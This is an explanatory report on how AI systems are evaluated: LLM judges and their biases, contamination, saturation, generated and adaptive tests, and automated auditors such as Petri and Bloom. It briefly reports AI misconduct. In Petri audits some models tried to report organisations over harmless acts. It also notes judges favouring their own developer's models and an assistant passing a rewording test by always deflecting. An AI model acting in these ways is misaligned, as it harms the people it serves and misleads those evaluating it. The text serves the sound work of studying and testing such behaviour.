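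With more than two models, a program looks for the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most probable. The ratings can then be used to compare models that voters never saw side by side. If B also beats a third model, C, in 64% of votes, C's rating is another 100 points lower, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. The prediction could be wrong if, say, C is much better than A at programming and voters happen to ask those two for code. Giving each model a single rating means assuming that one quality explains all the votes. The rating also depends on the mix of prompts, just as a behaviour rate depends on the mix of situations.

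### Tests with no reference

Testers can find a minimum error rate without reference answers. Suppose the airline asks its assistant about 200 tickets in two ways: "Can I change this for free?" and "Would I have to pay to change this?" If the assistant contradicts itself on 20 tickets, at least 20 of its 400 answers are wrong, an error rate of at least 5%. The true rate could be much higher, because the assistant could be consistently wrong about the other 180 tickets.

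The same approach works for forecasts, where the answers become known only after the test. A system that gives a flight a 70% chance of being late and a 50% chance of being on time has made a mistake whether or not the flight is late.

An assistant can pass a rewording test by telling every passenger to phone the helpline. A second test can catch this by changing a detail that should change the answer, such as the type of ticket. The testers must also check that the reworded questions still mean the same thing, which is surprisingly hard for questions about rules with exceptions.

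### How well AI judges agree with experts

Because experts are slow and expensive, AI models now do much of the grading. To check HealthBench's grader, OpenAI compared its judgments with physicians' on criteria that apply to many conversations. The comparison used macro-F1, which averages how well the grader identifies the criteria physicians marked as met and those they marked as not met. A perfect grader would score 1, and one that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.44, because physicians marked 77% as met.

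The original grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 responses and got 0.707. In *MeditronFO* (2026), an open model scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for individual physicians measured against their colleagues. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), AI judges scored between 0.667 and 0.674 on a subset of 52 conversations, below the physicians' agreement with one another, which was 0.728. AI judges are therefore roughly level with physicians on this benchmark, and which group scores higher depends on the cases. The judge in *ClinConsensus* (2026) averaged 0.826 on separate rubrics for Chinese medical conversations, so agreement also depends on the rubrics.

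Matching physicians is a modest standard here. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, although most cases had only two graders. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in marks. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Adding the missing details might reduce disagreement a little, though these factors explained only about 3% of the variation. Adding them would also defeat the purpose of some items, because HealthBench deliberately leaves out details to test whether a model asks for them.

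Agreement is lower in some other fields. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) cites a large comparison of creative marketing ideas in which AI judges agreed poorly with experts.

#### Biases

Average agreement can hide errors that always favour the same kind of answer. A judge may prefer longer answers, answers in a certain position or answers from its own family of models. In the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two replies and found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Newer judges may do better, but testers can check with one extra run per comparison, using both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict.

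A grader may favour models from its own developer, so when the two share a developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports the model's rank under a second grader. Judges also differ in severity, so *MeditronFO* compares models only under one grader and does not compare its scores with published ones. Beaty and colleagues used three judges and estimated each one's leniency statistically, much as item-response theory estimates difficulty. The correction removed differences between the judges' scales but did not change the ranking of models.

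#### Giving the judge a reference answer

Reference answers help most when the judge might get the question wrong itself. On mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt. It misjudged only 3 when they first had it solve the problem separately and then gave it that solution as a reference. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality of the reference also matters. A weak judge with good human-written references agreed with people more closely than a stronger judge with AI-written ones.

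A judge scoring open-ended work against a single reference answer may mark down a good reply for being different. A rubric that includes the necessary facts is often a reasonable compromise. A criterion such as "gives the new departure time as 14:10" is in effect a small reference answer.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort the rate of a rare behaviour. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose the airline's judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and the assistant promises a forbidden refund in 2% of conversations. In 1,000 conversations:

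- 20 contain a forbidden promise, and the judge flags 17 of them.
- 980 do not, and the judge flags 49 of them anyway.

The judge flags 66 cases, or 6.6%, which is more than three times the true rate. Almost three-quarters of those flags are false alarms. If the judge caught every real promise, the reported rate would rise to 6.9%, even further from the true rate. For rare behaviours, specificity therefore matters far more than sensitivity. The errors also make systems look more alike, because an assistant with twice the true rate, 4%, would have a reported rate of 8.2%, only about a quarter higher.

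If the airline knows both error rates, it can reverse the distortion:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 12%, the corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80, or 8.75%. An observed rate below 5% would give a negative result, which means chance or a wrong estimate of the judge's accuracy has affected the figures.

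*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the two error rates by having people label a sample of the judged outputs. It also gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from that sample. On Chatbot Arena votes, the correction reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six models tested.

#### When the correction fails

When the behaviour is rare, a small change in the judge's specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. If the judge flags 6.6% of conversations and its specificity is 94% instead of 95%, the corrected rate is 0.8% instead of 2%. If its specificity is 96%, the corrected rate is 3.2%. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, the airline would need people to label about 1,800 conversations that contain no forbidden promise.

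At a true rate of 2%, the airline would do better to have people count the promises in a random sample of conversations than to use their labels to correct the judge. By the variance formula of Lee and colleagues, correcting this judge takes about four times as many human labels for the same precision. When they tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena votes, none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The airline could also keep the judge as a filter. People would read the 66 flagged conversations to remove the false alarms, and a sample of the rest to estimate how many promises the judge missed.

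A judge may also be more accurate for one system than for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula. This is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. One judge of biology answers scored 0.38 on replies from one model and 0.09 on replies from another. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates can rank the models in the wrong order with apparently high confidence, as happened in one of the comparisons. The airline should therefore have people label replies from both assistants before comparing them.

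A judge with low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that judges monitoring AI agents that handle customers' transactions recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a judge flags nothing, even in cases known to be bad, the formula divides zero by zero, and the reported rate of 0% is compatible with any true rate.

### Why the scoring doesn't reveal what a test measures

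The eight tests the airline could build include behaviour tests with reference answers and capability tests without them. The honesty benchmark MASK uses both kinds of scoring. It checks accuracy against known facts, which are reference answers. The neutral answers it uses to detect lies are not reference answers, because they come from the system being tested.

Creativity is a capability with many valid outputs. AGC-Bench collects 67 text datasets on tasks such as writing stories and inventing metaphors, and 24 of them use an AI judge. Beaty and colleagues found that telling models to "be creative" raised their scores far more than turning on their reasoning did, and they take this as evidence that the benchmark measures creativity. The result also suggests that scores without the instruction partly reflect a tendency to give conventional answers. A tester who wants to measure the capability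 should include the instruction.

A rubric can test both capability and behaviour within one item. In HealthBench, recommending the correct dose requires knowledge, but almost any current model can ask a patient for missing details, so whether it does is mostly behaviour. A buyer who wants to measure capability and behaviour separately would need scores for each criterion.

### The pull towards what is easy to score

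The International Network's warning about the pull of automated scoring applies to the airline too. The airline's program can check in a second whether a passenger has a new seat, but it takes a person to notice that he left without understanding that his suitcase would arrive a day later. If the engineers see only the program's result, they will improve only how often passengers get a new seat.

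AI judges have weakened the tendency to test what is easy to score, because they can grade explanations and tone that no simple program could. The tendency remains because a criterion such as "mentions giving fluids" is easier to write and grade than one about whether the advice was wise. Automated tests also have an advantage over careful human review, because a developer can run them on every new version and catch a fault the same day.

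The Network recommends deciding deliberately whether to automate when designing each test, checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and using automated tests for screening alongside periodic human review. The airline could run the database check and a rubric on every version, and have staff read 50 conversations a month without consulting the rubric. If staff keep noticing a problem that the rubric doesn't cover, a new criterion is needed.

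## Fixed, refreshed and generated test items

Whenever the airline adds a criterion to its rubric or replaces some of its 40 requests, its new scores can no longer be compared with its old ones. People use "dynamic" for all four kinds of changing test: refreshed, generated, adaptive and interactive.

An environment that responds to the system may not protect a test against leaks the way refreshed or generated items do. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the ORACLE benchmark, in which a system feeds inputs to a hidden program to work out its rule. Each conversation is different, but the 96 hidden programs stay the same, so a developer who had them could train on them.

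### What a fixed test is good for

A fixed test takes little work to repeat, and it makes small gaps between systems easier to detect because they all answer the same items. Suppose two assistants answer the same 200 questions, and one gets 150 right and the other 140. Their results differ on only 20 questions, of which the higher-scoring assistant gets 15 right and the other gets 5. The lead is 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4, so it is probably real. If each assistant had received its own 200 questions, the margin would have been about 9 points, and the lead could easily have been due to chance.

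A fixed test also makes claims of progress easier to check. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that when a company announces that its AI has solved an open mathematical problem, outsiders often don't know how many other problems it failed on, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped. If every model attempts the same published list with the same budget and no help, outsiders know all of this and can compare later models with earlier ones. However, such a test can't show whether a model had already seen the answer.

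### Contamination

Contamination is hard to avoid because developers train language models on text from all over the internet, where published tests and close copies of them tend to end up. Suppose a system saw 15% of a test's items in training and answers 95% of those correctly, but only 60% of the rest. Its reported score is

0.15 × 95% + 0.85 × 60% ≈ 65%

If the leaked items are no easier than the others, the system's true score is 60%. Another system that had seen none of the items and scored 63% would look worse, although it is better. The distortion shrinks as systems improve. If the first system got 90% of the unseen items right, the leak would add less than one point to its score.

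Seeing an item in training doesn't guarantee a right answer. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions a GSM8K question that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong, though GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has been public since 2021.

What counts as a close copy is not always clear. In *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) count items that differ from the training text only in punctuation, synonyms or an added opening sentence. They acknowledge that others disagree, because it is hard to tell whether a model recalled such an answer or worked it out. The line is even less clear in research mathematics, where Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published proof to recombining known techniques, which can be legitimate research.

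Testers have several ways to look for contamination, all of them limited:

- They can search the training data for overlaps with the test, but developers rarely release that data, and exact matching misses reworded items.
- They can check whether a model completes a half-finished item from memory or does better on the original wording than on a paraphrase. Yang (2026), in *AdEval*, notes that some commercial models filter out verbatim training text, which hides the signs.
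- They can put a unique "canary string" in the test files, as the makers of BIG-Bench did, so that developers can find the files and remove them from the training data. This does nothing to stop a developer who wants a higher score.

### Rebuilding a test to measure the effect

A more direct method is to write new items of the same kind and compare the scores. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Testers need well over 1,000 items in each version to detect a 5-point drop reliably, so the airline could not do it with 40.

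GSM-Symbolic, from researchers at Apple, turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Scores tended to fall when only the numbers changed, though the strongest models' scores again fell only slightly. In another version, the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't, and scores fell by as much as 65%. That larger drop is weaker evidence of contamination because the extra clause also made the problems harder.

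Repeating these experiments on today's models would reveal little, because the models get nearly all of GSM8K right and about 5% of its reference answers are wrong. More recent evidence is mixed. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect whether a model saw the relevant code in training. But current models also do extremely well on unpublished mathematics problems. Contamination is therefore still a reason to distrust scores on a particular public test, but it can't explain most of the progress since 2024.

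### Saturation

A test can saturate even if its items never leak. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to its ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, and it may distinguish between models again as they improve.

To measure saturation they take the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide it by the standard error of that gap:

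R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and near 0 when the gap is large. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high.

That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculate the standard error. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test with n items as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 97% on a 400-item test and the fifth best scores 93%. With 20 effective items the index is 0.71, which is high. With all 400 it is 0.001, which is very low. When the researchers checked the effect of using the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order hardly changed. The index also doesn't take into account how near the scores are to the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from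 stagnation. It is safer to use it for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

Saturation was somewhat more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those under two years old (42.9%), but the trend was not statistically significant. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Larger tests were also less saturated, partly because of how saturation is calculated, although having more items does make it easier to tell models apart.

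#### FrontierMath Tier 4

Hard tests can now saturate in about a year. Epoch AI and more than 60 mathematicians released FrontierMath in November 2024 and meant it to stay difficult. Its problems were original and unpublished, and the best models at the time solved under 2% of them. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that mathematics professors and postdocs typically spent weeks preparing.

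| When | Leading model | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | 1 |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2 |

The final score is equivalent to 40 of the 41 problems Epoch AI keeps private. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem no AI had solved before. The problem's author said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

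The first and last scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7. But the corrections explain only a small part of the rise. At launch, all the models together had solved three problems. Even if they had deserved credit for all 12 corrected problems, they would have solved 15 out of 43, or 35%.

The errors also made the benchmark look further from saturation than it was. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* gives the best FrontierMath score at the time as 50%, by GPT-5.4 Pro, and reports that the benchmark's makers expected saturation within a year or two. But 42% of the problems in that version had errors. If every error made the listed answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%, and the model was already close to that limit.

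GPQA is another example. Its science questions were extremely hard for AI in early 2024 and close to saturated about a year later, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a personal post by a METR researcher. Epoch AI concludes that the old way of designing reasoning tests no longer works. It suggests that new tests give up at least one of four features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks that human experts do better than AI.

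FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Of the first five systems tested, each with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none. Choosing open problems makes contamination less likely but doesn't rule it out, because part or all of a solution may already be in the literature without anyone having connected it to the problem. Once someone publishes a proof, later models may also be trained on it.

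### How refreshed tests work and fail

Refreshed tests rely on the dates of their questions, because a question written after developers finished collecting a model's training data can't have been in it. LiveBench takes questions from recent sources, such as mathematics competitions of the past 12 months, and adds new ones every few months. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from contest sites such as LeetCode. To compare two models fairly, testers need questions newer than both models' training data.

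A model may already have seen a new question, because competitions reuse old problems. Somebody also has to keep collecting and checking the items, and Chen and colleagues report that the people who run live benchmarks often neglect the checking.

The main weakness of refreshed items is that their difficulty drifts. Suppose the airline replaces its requests every month with real ones from the month before, and its assistant handles 90% of simple requests and 50% of complicated ones. In July, 20% of the requests are complicated and the assistant scores 82%. In January, after snowstorms, 60% are complicated and the same assistant scores 66%. If a new assistant scores 74% on the January requests, it looks worse than the old one did in July, though it is 8 points better on the same requests. The remedy is to run at least one old system on every new version of the test, or to keep some secret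 items in all versions.

Small batches make drift harder to detect. First Proof, a test of research mathematics, comes out in batches of ten problems. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven right in the second batch. With ten problems, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, so a different score on the next batch would be weak evidence of progress.

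### How generated tests work and fail

Generated tests don't need a supply of recent material. Their makers use three main methods, which differ in how items go wrong.

**Templates.** The airline could write "Passenger [name] had a [type] ticket from [city] to [city] on [date]" and have a program fill in the gaps and work out the permitted flights. With 20 routes, 30 dates and 4 ticket types, it could make 2,400 requests. The answers would be right as long as the program worked correctly. But all the requests would pose the same kind of problem, and a developer with access to the generator could make unlimited practice material. A high score might then show that the assistant had learned the template, which real passengers' requests don't follow.

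DyVal, a generated reasoning test, starts from a random network of values, with later values calculated from earlier ones. For example, the network might be a = 4, b = 7, c = a + b and d = 2c. A program describes the network in sentences, and the model has to work out the final value, here 22. Testers can make the items harder by adding steps or connections, so they can control difficulty in a way that a refreshed test doesn't allow. It is unclear whether they can learn much from such puzzles about how well a model reasons in ordinary work.

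A language model can write new test questions about almost any subject, but it tends to make them too easy. AdEval therefore tests the new questions on a small model, Qwen-7B-Chat. If that model's accuracy differs from a target by 5 points or more, AdEval simplifies questions the model got wrong or makes harder versions of those it got right, then tests again. When the target is the small model's score on the original questions, contamination can distort it. If the model saw those questions in training, the target will be too high and AdEval will make the new questions too easy. Two sets of questions that are equally hard for a small model may also differ in difficulty for a large one.

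Wrong answers are a greater risk with this method. AdEval has several models vote on each question, but one example in the paper appears to have the wrong answer. The question asks for a pattern that matches any number of a's, then at least one b, then c or d. Option A does this, but the listed answer, option C, seems to accept strings with no b. LatestEval has a model write questions about recent texts, and human reviewers found that about 10% of the questions were unanswerable or unfaithful to the text.

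Generated questions seem to contain fewer errors when the model works out the solution before writing the question. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), one model read a textbook chapter, laid out a chain of reasoning steps and then wrote a question that required them. A second model checked each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. In random samples, experts found errors in 3% of the machine-learning questions and none in two sets of finance questions. Published error rates are 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. The experts checked roughly 300 questions altogether, so the true error rate for the finance questions could still be a few per cent.

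### Criteria for judging a changing test

Chen and colleagues propose six criteria for tests whose items change.

| Criterion | What it measures | What the airline could check |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | How often the listed answers are right | Staff solve a sample of new requests |
| Scalability | How many new items the testers get for their money | The cost of 100 more requests |
| Collision | How much separate versions overlap | The share of requests that recur |
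| Stability of complexity | How much difficulty varies between versions | An old assistant's score on each version |
| Diversity | How much new items differ from the originals and from each other | The number of distinct kinds of problem |
| Interpretability | Whether people can follow how an item came about | Whether staff can trace an answer to a fare rule |

A test can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Two sets of 40 requests drawn from the airline's 2,400 would share less than one request on average, so collision is low, but diversity is also low. In the survey's ratings of 22 benchmarks, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench get no credit for stable complexity, and the seven benchmarks that rely on a language model to write items get none for interpretability.

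The stability formula measures only how much complexity varies between versions, so a generator that made every version equally harder than the original test would get a perfect score. If models then scored lower on the new items, the drop could be mistaken for contamination. None of the six criteria covers construct validity, so a generator could meet them all and still produce items that test the wrong skill.

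### Keeping a fixed test secret

Testers can keep the advantages of fixed items by hiding the items instead of changing them. In July 2026 NIST (2026) set out such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation. Organisations submit an unpublished dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. It plans to publish each model's scores with their uncertainty. The first three tasks involve image analysis, and NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually. The programme had results from only one model at its launch, so it is too early to judge how well it works.

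A closed environment matters because sending secret test items to a company's model over the internet also gives them to the company. The airline could ask for a contract that forbids the supplier from keeping the airline's requests or training on them, but a breach would be hard to detect.

Having one outside body run the test also makes scores easier to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the model on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the benchmark's organisers, ARC Prize, reports 62.7% on a semi-private set of puzzles with their standard harness. The harness alone can change a score a great deal, so the gap doesn't prove contamination. A buyer comparing several models should use the organisers' figures, provided they tested all the models in the same way.

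Keeping test items private protects against memorisation but doesn't stop saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only 4 of their 60 were private, too few to rule out a difference. FrontierMath's problems were private too, and Tier 4 saturated after 14 months. A saturating score on a private test is still better evidence of ability than the same score on a public one.

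#### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't correct errors in questions they can't see. Errors in FrontierMath survived for a year and a half after its release. According to 量子位, OpenAI noticed more errors than expected during its own testing. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to review. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was higher. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking much the same. The old version was therefore reasonable for comparing models but a poor measure of how good each one was.

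OpenAI was able to notice the errors because it had paid for the benchmark and had access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a newsletter about the first version, states that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and that Epoch AI held back the other 20. This access could favour OpenAI's models, but it can't explain the overall rise in scores, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% without it.

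The makers of a secret test can make up for some of the lost scrutiny. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) links to 12 sample problems and gives the full prompt, the limits on each attempt and a list of changes. Outside experts could also audit the hidden items under a confidentiality agreement. If one developer has seen some of the items, the most useful extra figure is a separate score on the rest. If OpenAI's models did much better on the problems the company holds than on the others, and rival models did not, contamination would be the most likely explanation.

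## Adaptive and interactive tests

Refreshed and generated tests replace items between runs. In adaptive and interactive tests, the system's actions during a run affect what it faces next. This can make a test shorter or more realistic, but also changes what the score means.

Burden and colleagues distinguish several ways to summarise results. An aggregate summary is an average over the items. An extreme summary reports the best or worst result, and a functional summary describes how results vary with a feature of the items, such as difficulty. For the airline's assistant, the three could look like this (the figures are invented):

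| Summary | Result | What the airline learns |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 75% of 40 requests | How well the assistant handles this mix of requests |
| Estimated ability | θ = 0.8 | It has an even chance on requests of difficulty 0.8 |
| Worst case found | In one of 500 simulated conversations it cancelled a whole family's booking | This failure is possible |

The average predicts how often the assistant will succeed with passengers only if the 40 requests resemble the ones passengers actually make. The ability estimate and the worst case don't show how often the assistant will succeed or fail, and the airline can't work that out from them without knowing what its passengers ask.

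### Choosing the most informative item

Suppose the airline has a bank of 400 requests and knows from earlier assistants' results how difficult and how discriminating each one is. An adaptive test then runs as a loop:

1. Start with a provisional estimate of the assistant's ability, θ.
2. Pick the unused request that carries the most information at that estimate.
3. Run the assistant on it and score the result.
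4. Update the estimate and its standard error.
5. Stop if the standard error is below a limit set in advance. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Under the two-parameter logistic model, the information in an item is

I = a²p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the system succeeds and a is the item's discrimination. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. If the tester is already almost certain of the result, seeing it adds little. For a system with θ = 0 and items with a = 1.5, the formula gives:

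| Item difficulty | Chance of success | Information | Items needed to match 20 at b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 20 |
| b = 1 | 18% | 0.34 | 34 |
| b = 2 | 4.7% | 0.10 | 111 |
| b = 3 | 1.1% | 0.02 | 460 |

The total information is the sum of the information from each item, and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of that total. Twenty items at b = 0 give a total of 11.25 and a standard error of about 0.30. Halving that error takes four times as many items.

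In practice the test needs a few more items than this, because θ is unknown at the start. Suppose the program models abilities as a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. It begins with a request at b = 0. If the assistant succeeds, the estimate rises to about 0.5, and the next request has a difficulty near 0.5. If the assistant fails that one, the estimate drops to about 0.1. The steps get smaller as results accumulate.

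#### Savings and errors on language models

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann and colleagues applied this rule to models at successive stages of training. In a simulation with HellaSwag, a benchmark where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, the most informative items changed drastically as ability rose. A short fixed test suited to the early stages would therefore have provided little information about the later ones. On the knowledge test MMLU, the adaptive method used a fiftieth of the items, yet its scores fluctuated less during training and better predicted how models ranked on related benchmarks.

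*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports needing up to 90% fewer items on several benchmarks, and an even larger reduction on HellaSwag, where about 40 of some 5,600 items were enough. The ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by about 0.15 on average. For an item with a = 1.5, an error of that size would change a predicted 50% chance of success to 56%. This is accurate enough to estimate a model's ability roughly, but not to distinguish between the top models.

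*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends the method from right-or-wrong questions to continuous scores, such as the marks a judge gives, and uses it to rank models.

How many items an adaptive test saves depends on what the tester wants to find out. Suppose the airline tests two assistants until each has a standard error of 0.30. The margin of error on the difference between them is then about 0.83. If the weaker assistant has a 50% chance of succeeding on a request, the other would need a chance of about 78% before the airline could be confident that it was better. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, warns that telling two close models apart may take almost the full benchmark. Choosing items one after another also takes longer than running them all at once, so a test with fewer items may not finish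 sooner.

#### Relying on earlier models

An adaptive test needs an estimate of each item's difficulty, which usually comes from earlier models' results. Unless someone has already published those results, collecting them takes many full evaluations. The estimates may also fit new models badly. Ling and colleagues found that when new models are far stronger than the old ones, methods based on past results can lose much of their advantage, and a random sample of items can do about as well.

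The errors can be hard to notice. Suppose earlier assistants struggled with fare tables, so every request with a table has a difficulty of 2. A new assistant reads tables easily but is otherwise average. An adaptive test that begins with ordinary requests may never give it a table, and will estimate its ability as near 0. If a few lucky early successes lead the test to the table requests, the assistant will pass one after another and the estimate will climb. The standard error won't reveal the problem, because its formula assumes the difficulties are correct. The airline could guard against this by adding some randomly chosen requests to every test and checking whether the ability estimate predicts the results on those requests.

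A leaked item also distorts the score more in a test of 20 items than in one of 400, especially if it is a hard item that few earlier models could answer.

### People who search for failures

An adaptive ability test selects items that the system has an even chance of answering correctly, while other tests use items on which it fails. An early example of the latter is Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021 for testing language models. People wrote inputs that they hoped a model would get wrong but other people would get right. Others checked that the model, not the writer, had made the mistake. Developers could train a better model on the collected examples and put it on the platform for another round, so the test became harder as models improved.

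The examples from such a search are useful for training and diagnosis, but comparing models on them is unfair. Suppose assistants A and B each fail 10% of requests, but their failures are unrelated. The airline's staff search until they have 100 requests that A always fails. On this collection A scores 0% and B about 90%, although the two are equally good. In a fairer comparison, the same people would search for each assistant's failures separately, for the same amount of time.

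A longer search is more likely to find a failure. If a failure occurs in 0.5% of conversations, testers have a 22% chance of finding it in 50 random conversations and a more than 99% chance in 1,000. Skilled searchers do better than random sampling, so testers who report that they found no failure should also state who searched and for how long.

### Automated auditors

Human searchers are slow, and their results depend on who is available. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to automate much of the work. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. In the airline example, a grieving passenger might ask for a forbidden refund from an assistant that has access to the refund tool. An AI model called the auditor plays the passenger, makes up the tools' responses and adapts to what the assistant does over several turns. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the assistant's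 conduct.

Petri's first published audit covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Some models tried to report an organisation for wrongdoing even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea. The models seem to have reacted partly to how the story was told instead of weighing the harm. A fixed test would have caught this only if it had included harmless cases.

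When a company's audit tool ranks the company's own model first, outsiders need to repeat the audit. In May 2026, Anthropic handed its testing tool Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. The version released at the same time lets researchers adjust the auditor and the tested model separately, which makes it easier to check how much the results depend on the auditor.

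#### From scenarios to a rate

Petri explores many kinds of conduct, while Bloom, another of Anthropic's tools, measures one behaviour across many scenarios. The researcher supplies a description of the behaviour and, if available, some example transcripts. One model works out what the behaviour involves and how it might appear. An ideation agent then writes scenarios designed to bring it out, each with a situation, a simulated user and an environment. Another agent runs the scenarios, simulating the user and the tools. A judge model scores each transcript, and another model analyses the whole set.

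Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, which Anthropic defines as the proportion of runs whose score for the behaviour exceeds a threshold. Suppose the judge gives the airline's assistant a score from 1 to 10 for misleading passengers in each of 100 runs, with these results:

| Judge's score | Runs |
|---|---|
| 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 15 |
| 1 | 75 |

The elicitation rate is 10% if only scores above 7 count and 25% if scores above 5 count, though the average score is 2.45 either way. Both rates are shares of attempts to provoke the behaviour, so neither estimates how often the assistant misleads real passengers.

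#### Whether auditors agree

The auditor's settings also affect the result. In a study of how strongly models favour themselves when judging several options, Anthropic varied the length of the conversations, the number of example transcripts and the auditor's reasoning effort. The measured rates of bias changed, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias of the four models each time. Comparisons between models may therefore be more stable than the rates themselves, at least when the gaps are large. But the study covered only one behaviour, and a different auditor model might find weaknesses that the first one missed.

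Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Anthropic had people score 40 transcripts and compared their scores with those of several judge models. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the newer model agreed less with people. Scores may therefore not be comparable after a tester switches to the latest model as judge.

New versions of a tool create the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests harder for models to recognise as tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from version 1. Testers can keep old transcripts and rescore them with the current judge. This corrects for changes in the judge, but it doesn't show how a new auditor would have tested the old model.

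### Environments that respond to the system

A test environment can respond to what a model does even when nobody is looking for failures. For example, if an airline's assistant asks a simulated passenger about her connection, it learns something it would have missed by booking at once. Two assistants given the same request can therefore soon face different problems.

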